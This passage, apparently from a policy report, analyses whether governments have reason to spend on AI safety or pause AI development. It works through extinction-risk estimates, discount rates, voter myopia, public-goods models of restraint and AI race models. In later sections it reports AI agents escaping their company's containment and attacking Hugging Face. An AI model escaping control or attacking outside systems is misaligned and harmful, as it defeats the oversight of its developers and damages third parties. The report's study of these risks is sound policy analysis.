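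The objection is somewhat weaker if the cost is spread over many years. Much of a $30 trillion advantage would be future income, and people who expect to be richer may miss that income less than they would miss a cut in what they spend now. Martin and Pindyck express willingness to pay as a permanent cut in consumption, which can't exceed 100%. In one of their standard cases, a death is as bad as an 88% fall in a person's consumption. Applying their formula in that case to a 1% chance that everyone dies gives a permanent cut of about 6.5%. For the United States that is roughly $1.2 trillion a year, which adds up to $30 trillion in about 25 years. So a threshold near one percentage point is defensible for a cost spread over decades, though it is much less secure than the threshold for research.

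Reducing the risk of extinction might also deserve a higher value than reducing the risk of ordinary accidents. People in great danger will spend more to escape it, because money is no use to them if they die. In Hammitt's calculations, someone with an even chance of surviving the year values a small reduction in risk about twice as highly as someone who is fairly safe. Dread and the scale of a catastrophe probably raise the value too, but Hammitt considers the evidence on the size of these effects weak. Extinction would also kill the family members who usually survive the victim of a car crash.

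### The lives that delay would cost

Counting only living people can also weaken the case for restraint. If advanced AI would cure the diseases that now kill people, each year of delay would lead to more deaths. Shulman and Thornley use a projection that about 6.5% of Americans alive today will die of ordinary causes over the next decade, or 0.65% a year. If AI could save all of them, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.65 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused, even ignoring economic losses.

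*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once is then better than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. But most real decisions are about when to launch, and safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is often a few months or years. In many of them, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly, because researchers learn most from testing the system itself.

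How much extinction risk is worth accepting depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes as people get richer. Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. If the benefit diminishes slowly, the paper finds that society should accept up to a 33% chance of extinction. If it diminishes faster, the limit falls to 2% or less, but rises to around 25% if AI also halves mortality. Houlden (2024) extends this analysis and finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker when society can pause to work on safety or can grow without advanced AI.

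None of this is a reason to avoid safety spending that causes no delay. A government that expects the cures to arrive has reason to fund safety research and perhaps to accept a short pause, but not a long one. If it doubts they will arrive, it can leave out the lives they would save when deciding whether to wait.

### Whether governments do what is best for their citizens

Even if the country would gain, its government might not act. American agencies must compare costs and benefits when they write major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that gave the comparison too little weight. But those requirements apply only to regulations, so a president deciding whether to slow an industry that competes with China can ignore them.

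Pandemic prevention is a fair test of how governments behave, because Covid-19 showed that the danger is real. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that it cost the United States $16 trillion. At that estimate, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year to the country, even if no other country contributed. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley found that funding for pandemic prevention had not increased much since, even though more than a million Americans had died.

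Their explanation is that few people have an interest in working for a safer world, even though many would benefit from one. A citizen who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians win few votes by preventing disasters that the public rarely thinks about. Olson's problem therefore also arises within the country. The United States may gain enough to pay for AI safety alone, but the 340 million people who would have to demand it are a latent group.

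## Why governments count only part of the risk

A government acts on the danger it believes in, discounts future losses, and usually has the next election or party congress in mind. The US government can therefore treat the $3,400 trillion that extinction would cost the United States as a far smaller loss. Discounting matters little if the danger is only a few years away. Disbelief and short political horizons can lead a government to ignore nearly all of the loss, although some safety research is cheap enough to be worth funding even then.

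### How low an estimate has to be

The median of 5% or 10% that Jones used comes from the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The final version appeared in October 2025, but the 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023. The questions were about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

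Newer estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). For the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

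Grace and colleagues also report results from a 2022 study of superforecasters and experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adds the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% or 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
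| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

None of these numbers deserves much trust. The researchers who gave a median of 10% were asked only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. Another group was asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind and gave a median of 5%, even though that includes loss of control. In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention a study in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates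 were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Metaculus users have a reason to give low estimates, since no one would be alive to collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

Individual experts disagree even more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for decades, puts it above 95%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right.

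A government can act without settling who is right about the size of the risk. It should weight each view by how likely that view is to be correct, and take the average. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the people who put the risk at 10% are right, and a 90% chance that there is no risk, its own estimate should be 1%. To get down to 0.01%, it would have to be 99.9% sure that there is no risk.

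The next table gives the lowest risk estimate at which an effort is still worth its cost to the United States, based on the $3,400 trillion stake.

| Cost | Effort removes 1% of the risk | Effort removes 10% | Effort removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0006% |
| $0.3 trillion | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| $30 trillion | 88% | 9% | 1.8% |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is high enough to justify a good deal of research. At that level of risk, removing the danger completely would be worth about $13 trillion. A $0.3 trillion research programme would therefore pay for itself if it removed about one-fortieth of the danger, but restraint costing $30 trillion would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of it.

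These thresholds are for a catastrophe that kills everyone. If AI killed a tenth of Americans, the stake would be a tenth as large and every threshold would be ten times as high. Estimates up to 2100 cover decades that many of today's Americans won't live to see, so the panel's figures for 2050 are a better guide to the danger they face.

In Jones's model, too, there is a level of risk below which a country should spend nothing. The first dollar achieves the most, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is. It is worth spending only if

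α × φ × δ₀ × v > 1

where v is the value of surviving, in the same units as the spending. With the baseline values, the cut-off is a risk of about 0.24% over ten years. Correcting the model's tenfold understatement of the cost raises it to about 2.4%. The cut-off is this high because Jones assumes that money buys little safety. A government that doubts whether safety research works may therefore have as much reason to hold back as one that doubts the danger.

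Growiec and Prettner show what someone would have to believe to arrive at a very low figure. They break the risk into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. The chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start is p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The total risk is

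p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If each probability is 50%, the total is 19%. The total falls to 0.01% if, for example, the arrival of such AI has a 50% probability and the other three probabilities are 1% each. Splitting a risk into steps can mislead, since adding a necessary step lowers the total and adding another route to disaster raises it. Still, a government needs more than general uncertainty to arrive at 0.01%. It must be confident, for instance, that AI almost certainly won't take over, and it should be able to explain why it is confident.

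### Treating an unprecedented danger as impossible

A government may also have no estimate of the danger and plan as if it didn't exist. Psychologists and legal scholars have found that people misjudge rare disasters in two opposite ways.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of them in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people respond to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Their subjects would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. This kind of fear makes governments spend too much on unlikely disasters.

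Jonathan Wiener described the opposite mistake in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). People ignore extremely rare disasters because nobody remembers one and because sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Courts and voters normally punish officials who let a disaster happen, but they can't if the disaster kills them too. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner think governments currently behave as if the probability of extinction were about zero. They point out that governments can't learn from this mistake, because nobody would be left to do so.

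Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that people find it hard to think about dangers they have never experienced. He also suggested judging how seriously a government takes a danger of unknown probability by calculating the probability that would justify its spending. By this test, a US government that turned down a $10 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk would be acting as if the risk were below 0.003%, less than a hundredth of the superforecasters' estimate.

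Until September 2026, Wiener's account fitted AI well. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google over safety fears in 2023, and several researchers later left OpenAI and Anthropic with similar warnings (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). None of them drew as much attention as Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who then resigned from Anthropic and, in a post, accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views within days, and national news programmes interviewed Coxon about the end of humanity.

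The experts' estimates can't explain the change, since AI researchers had given theirs three years earlier. Smith isn't sure why this warning spread when the others hadn't, but suggests the Hugging Face attack and AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem as possible reasons. Either would support Wiener's account, because each was a recent event people could think of.

It is less clear that the public has since shifted to Sunstein's kind of neglect. A strong reaction to a 5% risk of extinction isn't obviously excessive. The public was also less pessimistic than the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, at least before the September alarms. The public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Fear could still distort government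 spending by drawing money towards whichever disaster is easiest to picture.

### Discounting the value of future lives

The discount rate is the percentage by which officials reduce the value of a cost or benefit for each year they must wait for it. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)ᵗ

today, where r is the discount rate. At 7%, preventing a loss of $100 ten years from now is worth $51.

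US agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for analysing regulations. The 2003 version set two rates, 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflected what savers earned on long-term government debt after inflation, and the 7% rate reflected the average return on private investment before tax. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, mainly because interest rates had fallen, and allowed even lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version, which restored the 3% and 7% rates.

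| Years until the loss | Value kept at 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 74% | 51% |
| 30 | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| 100 | 14% | 5% | 0.1% |

Discounting weakens the case for safety less if the danger comes soon. The earliest forecast that Growiec and Prettner list for AI that can do all valuable work is 2027. Coxon thinks that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Even at a 7% annual discount rate, a catastrophe in 2030 would count for at least three-quarters as much as one today. For the United States, the risk reduction needed to justify a $0.3 trillion programme would rise from 0.009 percentage points to about 0.012.

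Others expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century. At an annual discount rate of 7%, a loss in 2050 keeps about 20% of its value, compared with 62% at 2%. But the panel may well have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks three to four hours long with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already passed the three-hour mark.

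Two other factors reduce the effect of discounting. Officials raise the value of a statistical life as people get richer, which offsets part of the annual discount. And discounting lowers a measure's value relative to its cost only if the cost comes before the benefit, as it does for a research programme. The cost of restraint is mostly lost future income, so officials would have to discount much of that too.

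Officials don't always follow official rates. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people's average discount rate was about 33% a year. A leader that impatient would count a loss three years away at 43% of its full value, and a loss ten years away at 6%.

Even a low official discount rate sharply reduces the weight given to distant generations. At 2%, a life lost in 100 years counts for 14% as much as one lost today, and at 7% it counts for about a thousandth as much. Many philosophers reject this, arguing that a death is no less bad for happening later. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no gain from faster growth could justify giving it up. Any positive discount rate makes that value finite, so a government that uses one may prefer rapid growth followed by extinction to slow growth without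 extinction.

### Whether the threat of extinction makes people less patient

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that a higher risk of extinction should make people discount the future more. People have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see, so they should become less willing to pay for anything that benefits them later, including protection from extinction.

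In the model, each year a person may die individually, with probability m, or humanity may die out, with probability M. Someone who cares only about their own life multiplies the value of each further year by (1 − m)(1 − M), because either danger would kill them. Someone who cares equally about their descendants multiplies it by 1 − M if the population is steady, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Extinction risk therefore reduces the value of the future however much people care about their descendants.

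Suppose each year of humanity's existence is equally valuable. If the annual risk of extinction is M, the expected number of years is 1/M. Lowering the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% a year extends humanity's expected future from 500 years to 1,000. Lowering it from 1% to 0.9% is the same reduction in percentage points, but extends the expected future only from 100 years to 111. When the remaining risk is high, removing a little of it achieves less, because something else will probably cause extinction soon anyway.

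The effect is much weaker for people who care only about their own lives. If they would otherwise live another 40 years on average, the first reduction gives them about 1.4 extra years and the second about 0.8. The paradox therefore weakens the case for safety based on living citizens less than it weakens the longtermist case.

The paradox also depends on the risk continuing year after year. If AI poses a single large danger in the 2030s and little afterwards, the people who survive it can expect a long future, and a larger danger makes removing it more valuable. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe a particular measure will work, since those people can lower their estimate of the risk and approve the measure at the same time. This exception covers most real decisions, because nobody has reason to pay for a safety programme they expect to fail. The argument is better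 at explaining why despair might spread, since people who think the danger is both large and unavoidable have no reason to invest in anything with distant benefits.

### Elections and short terms

Election results support the claim that preventing disasters wins few votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party won more votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as reinforcing buildings before a storm, had no detectable effect on the vote.

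Preparedness was still the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented about $15 of later damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the government's average yearly spending was $195 million on preparedness and about $3 billion on relief.

The study can't show exactly why voters behave this way. Relief goes to identifiable people who have just suffered, while preparedness is a small expense that few people notice, so its effect on votes may be too small to measure. AI safety has the same disadvantages, and voters have no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from. If a president slowed AI development and nothing terrible happened, nobody could prove that the slowdown had been necessary, but everyone would see a fall in the stock market.

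Short terms in office can also make leaders overlook much of the risk. The panel estimates that, if AI progress is rapid, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. A leader who looks no further than 2030 counts only a fifth of the risk up to 2050.

These reductions multiply. Suppose a government believes the risk is a tenth of its true size, counts only the fifth of it that comes before 2030, and discounts that part by 7% a year for three years. It would then count only about 1.6% of a safety measure's real value. A $10 billion research programme would still seem worthwhile if it lowered the true risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. A $300 billion programme would need to lower it by half a point, and restraint costing $30 trillion would need to lower it by 54 points, which is impossible if the true risk is 5%.

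The few leaders who make these decisions may also accept a risk that the average citizen would refuse. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of governments and AI companies are exceptionally willing to take risks, judging by those leaders' careers and public statements.

A one-party state might be able to plan further ahead. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and since 2018 the constitution has not limited how many terms a president may serve. Someone who expects to be in power in 2035 has a personal reason to avoid a disaster in 2034. China's leaders can also impose burdens now for later benefits without losing an election.

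China's record on preventing disasters gives this idea only limited support. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built a national system for reporting infectious diseases, but local officials still held back information about the early Covid-19 cases in Wuhan. Officials who answer to their superiors instead of to voters have reasons to hide bad news, and a censored press makes hiding it easier. China's top leaders make the decisions about AI, so local officials' incentives matter less, but the leaders still depend on others to report accidents and near misses. A long horizon would also make Xi care more about who leads in AI in 2035, so it would increase the race payoff as well as the stake.

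### Whether public alarm changes the incentive

Politicians have more reason to prevent a disaster once voters worry about it, and by late September 2026 many Americans were worried about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

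Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argued in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) that such opinions could change what states do. They argued that a state decides whether to race according to how bad it believes losing control would be, and that expert statements and polls suggested this belief was growing stronger. In a 2023 YouGov poll, for example, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. But polls measure public opinion, and a government needs a reason to adopt the public's view. In a democracy, the main reason is fear of losing votes.

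So far that fear has affected the two parties unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. President Trump, who can't run again in 2028, therefore leads a party whose voters are no more worried than before. Democrats have more to gain from taking up the issue. Smith reports that Barack Obama urged them to focus on the risk, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

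Public alarm may also fade. The September polls came within weeks of Coxon's resignation, and they didn't show whether anyone would change their vote over AI. A smaller disaster could renew the pressure. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect warning events to lead to protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. Such a warning would help only if the first serious failure were small enough to survive and governments then dealt with its cause as well as the damage.

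Even lasting public concern might not lead to the measures that most reduce the risk of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, which suggests that voters would accept some sacrifice for safety. But 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. A president could satisfy many of these voters with rules against misuse that cost the industry little and leave the danger of losing control of AI largely unchanged.

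## Whether one actor's effort can lower the total risk

How far one actor can lower the risk depends on how its effort combines with the efforts of others. Even if the United States valued its escape from extinction at $3,400 trillion, it would have no reason to pause AI development if the pause left the risk unchanged. Some AI safety work is like a vaccine, which can protect people everywhere even if only one country discovers it, and some is like a quarantine, which may protect nobody if one country ignores it.

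### The sum, the best effort and the weakest effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways of combining efforts in 1983, and Hal Varian illustrates them with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If safety depends on the strength of a single wall that every builder helps strengthen, the efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the weakest effort counts. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, only the best effort counts.

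Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, applied the same distinction to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Developing the polio vaccines depended on the best effort. An American charity paid for the research on both vaccines, and Barrett judges that the benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost, which meets Olson's condition. Preventing drug resistance depends on the weakest effort, because bacteria that become resistant in one careless country can spread to all the others.

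Olson's theory relies on one member wanting the good much more than the rest, and that helps in only two of the three cases. In the earlier square-root example, if each acted alone, the member with 60% of the benefit would buy 144 units of protection and the member with 30% would buy 36. Suppose only these two can supply protection.

| How efforts combine | 60% member supplies | 30% member supplies | Protection for everyone |
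|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| The best one counts | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| The weakest one counts | 36 | 36 | 36 |

When the weakest effort counts, the 60% member would be willing to go beyond 36 units, but the extra effort would not help unless the other member matched it. Varian shows that the actor with the most to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection in the first two cases, and the actor with the least to gain relative to its costs sets it in the third. There, a government that cares a great deal about extinction can achieve no more than its least concerned rival will match, unless it pays or pressures that rival to do more.

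When the best effort determines the outcome, each willing supplier may wait for another, a problem Olson noted in privileged groups. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, expects national leaders to wait in this way. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn and found the most free-riding when the best effort counted and the least when the weakest did. When the weakest effort counts, anyone who shirks spoils the good for themselves too.

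### Where the parts of AI safety belong

Discovering an alignment method looks like a best effort. AI Impacts (2016) put the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in the same class as defending the Earth from asteroids, and expected that a government in charge of AI development and not in a race would probably make a substantial attempt to solve it. Blomquist and colleagues also treat basic advances as best efforts. Their examples are formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and techniques that keep a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

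But a published method protects people only from the systems that use it. Similarly, one country's research produced the polio vaccines, but eradication needs every country to use them. In 2007, Barrett noted in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* that the virus survived in trouble spots such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. An alignment method may need extra computing power, make a model less useful or delay its release. Rivals will probably adopt it if these drawbacks are small or if it improves their products, as training on people's ratings did. If the drawbacks are large, one actor's best effort can still produce the method, but the protection depends on the developer least willing to accept them.

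A lone supplier also works on its own problem first. Barrett cites an estimate that only 10% of the world's medical research money in 2000 went to the diseases that account for 90% of the disease burden on the world's poorest people. Polio also threatened rich countries, so poor countries got a vaccine that suited them. A leading AI company will design safety methods for its own models, and whether those methods suit a rival's models depends on how similarly the two companies build them.

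Restraint resembles a weakest-effort problem, in which the result depends on whoever does the least, because one developer that carries on can still build the dangerous system. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Most of them work for companies that could have slowed down by themselves, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

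Restraint is in one respect harder to supply than other weakest-effort goods, because once every other developer has stopped, the last one may have the most to gain by continuing. By contrast, the last country with a disease such as smallpox usually has a strong reason to eliminate it, because it can then stop vaccinating. Barrett's book has a separate category for restraint, "mutual restraint", which covers the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on testing them. According to the book's table, which AI Impacts reproduces, such goods need no financing, but agreements to supply them are hard to enforce. Blomquist and colleagues use only the three basic types, and none of their examples is a pause. Their weakest-effort example is basic safety and monitoring in every country where companies develop or use AI.

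Testing and security lie in between. Cornes (2007) analyses such intermediate goods, including "weaker-link" ones, for which the smallest effort matters most but larger efforts still add something. One laboratory can write a good test for everybody, but each developer has to run it on its own models and act on the result. Blomquist and colleagues class writing common testing standards as a good that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, but they warn that developers may move to countries with laxer rules. That suggests the standards are closer to a good that depends on the weakest effort once they impose any burden on developers.

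Someone who wants to steal a leading model can likewise choose the least protected of the companies that have one. Barrett counts securing nuclear materials among the weakest-effort goods for much the same reason. Still, whatever its competitors do, a company that strengthens its containment makes its own agents less likely to escape, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

### Three cases of stopping alone

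How closely restraint resembles a weakest-effort problem depends on where the risk comes from. In this example, two developers are building dangerous AI, and one stops for good while the other continues. The percentages are invented.

| Where the risk comes from | Total risk if both continue | Total risk if one stops | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer carries an independent 10% risk | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
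| The same, but the remaining developer's risk rises to 15% | 19% | 15% | 4 points |
| A single 10% risk attaches to whoever deploys first | 10% | 10% | None |

When the risks are independent, humanity survives only if it escapes both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The total risk is therefore 19%. If p₁ is the risk from the developer that stops, p₂ the risk from the other, and Δ any increase in the other's risk as a result, the gain is

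p₁ × (1 − p₂) − Δ

In the first row this is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percentage points. One developer's restraint lowers the total risk even though the other ignores it, so the risk here depends more on the sum of their efforts than on the weakest effort.

The reduction in total risk from one developer stopping shrinks only slowly as the number of competitors grows. If five developers each carry an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41%, and one of them stopping lowers it by 6.6 percentage points. The reduction shrinks because more competitors make it more likely that another developer will cause a catastrophe anyway.

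The second row allows for a reaction to one company stopping. Its customers, investors and staff may move to the other company, which can then go faster or take on more than it can safely manage. Barrett describes a similar effect in climate policy, called leakage. Countries that cut their emissions raise costs for their own industry, so some production and pollution moves abroad. In the AI example, leakage removes more than half of the gain from stopping. If the remaining developer's risk rose above 19%, stopping would make everyone less safe.

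The gains of 9 points and 4 points are both far above the roughly 0.9 points that the United States needs to justify restraint costing $30 trillion. But if each developer carries a risk of only 1%, stopping one of them lowers the total risk by 0.99 points, which barely justifies the cost. If the other developer's risk then rises to 1.5%, the gain falls to 0.49 points, which is too little. So for someone with a moderate estimate of the danger, the rival's reaction can determine whether restraint is worth the cost.

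In the third row, the danger comes from the technology, whoever builds it. Perhaps everyone trains AI in much the same way, and the first system above some level of ability will either escape human control or make later systems safe. If one developer stops, the other builds that system first. If the other developer is less careful and its system would carry a 15% risk, stopping raises the total risk from 10% to 15%.

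Escapes like the one in the summer of 2026 fit the first row best, since every company that runs powerful agents adds another chance of an accident. The arrival of the first superintelligence may be closer to the third row. An actor that is unsure which row applies should average across them. For instance, if it gives the first and third rows equal weight, it should expect stopping to gain 4.5 points.

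Even in the third case, a leader can lower the risk on its own by using its lead for safety work. Suppose each month of safety work before deployment lowers the 10% risk by one percentage point, and a rival that does no such work is four months behind. By waiting just under four months, the leader gets the risk down to about 6%. If it waits longer, the rival deploys first and the risk is 10% again. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, quotes a plan of this kind from the blogger Scott Alexander. Careful companies would build dangerous AI well ahead of the others, work on its safety, and wait to release it until just before less careful rivals would overtake them.

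The plan depends on a long enough lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Gaining a longer lead means accelerating first, which is why Vitalik sees little practical difference between Alexander's plan and an openly nationalist race. Acceleration leaves everyone else less time to prepare, and some of the time the leader later spends on safety only makes up for that lost time.

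Safety research can lower the total risk as much as stopping can. Suppose one of the two developers in the first row publishes a method that halves the risk from any system that uses it. If both adopt it, the total falls from 19% to 9.75%, slightly lower than if one of them had stopped. If only the inventor adopts it, the total is 14.5%. In the third row, where stopping doesn't lower the risk, a method that both adopt still cuts it from 10% to 5%. The inventor can often make adoption more likely by making the method cheaper to use, so it should put part of its effort into that.

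### Whether followers slow down when a leader stops

All three cases assume that the remaining developer would have got just as far without the one that stopped. A leader's pause may lower the risk by more than these cases show, because followers learn from its methods, train their models on its models' outputs, and hurry to respond to its releases. If a pause removes these advantages and some of the pressure, the remaining developer may become slower and more careful. If its risk fell from 10% to 5%, one company's stopping would lower the total in the first row from 19% to 5%, a reduction of 14 percentage points. In the third row, slower followers would give everyone more time for safety research before the first deployment.

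When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it reported how much a weaker model can gain from a stronger one's outputs. A mid-sized model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition after practising by trial and error. The same model solved 73% when it was trained instead on answers that R1 had produced. R1 was DeepSeek's own model, but a company with enough access to a rival's answers could use the same technique, known as distillation. DeepSeek also thought that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more large-scale training, so distillation helps followers catch up much more than it helps them overtake.

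The main counterargument is that followers catch up quickly, so a pause would soon be useless. It often rests on Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. But the size of the gap doesn't show what would happen if the leaders stopped. Followers would stay a few months behind whether they copied everything or worked independently at the same speed after a later start. After a pause, the copiers would slow down once they had matched the leaders' last models, while the independent developers would keep going and surpass those models. The experiment with R1 suggests that copying is useful, but it can't show how much of the followers' progress depends on it.

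The effect of a pause on followers also depends on who pauses. If Anthropic stopped alone, followers would lose little, because they could still learn from OpenAI and Google. The US government could stop all three companies at once, which would leave followers with much less to learn from. Even then, the effect would be delayed, because followers could keep copying models already public.

A leader could also keep its outputs from followers by not releasing new models, while still improving them. The argument from copying therefore supports secrecy at least as much as restraint, and secrecy does not reduce the risk inside the leader's own laboratory. If the leader also keeps its safety methods secret, it loses the benefit of having rivals adopt them.

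A leading company could learn how its followers would react by pausing conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that the company halt its work on capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. This would limit the company's losses if its rivals carried on. Varian's model gives some support for going first. When safety depends on the weakest effort and both actors move at once, each may do nothing because it expects the other to do nothing. If one moves first and the other can see it, the second will match the first's effort, up to the level it wants for itself. But the model leaves out the benefit of being ahead, so a rival that values the lead more than the protection might not match the effort at all.

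Irving concedes that a conditional pause may be no easier to obtain than an unconditional one, because the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence. A rival that released nothing for six months, for example, might have joined the pause, run short of chips, or continued in secret.

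## How the prize for winning an AI race changes the calculation

This report has so far treated a pause as a loss of growth and position, using $30 trillion as an illustration. Much of that loss depends on what rivals do. An actor that stops while others continue gives up the race payoff, which is what it would gain by reaching very capable AI first or lose by coming second. Researchers who model AI races agree that a large enough race payoff can outweigh the fear of catastrophe, but they disagree about whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe affects actors' decisions once the race is under way.

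Later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their race, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's enmity, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as disaster. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to μ and nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses a safety level of

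μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. Two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67% risk, because a team with a narrow lead has to cut corners to keep it.

Enmity is the loss from defeat divided by the loss from disaster. If disaster would be ten times as bad as defeat, enmity is 0.1, and the two teams that don't know their capabilities take every precaution. So the size of the potential loss from disaster does restrain the race in this case, provided that both teams consider disaster that much worse than defeat.

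### When a state would pause although its rival races

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
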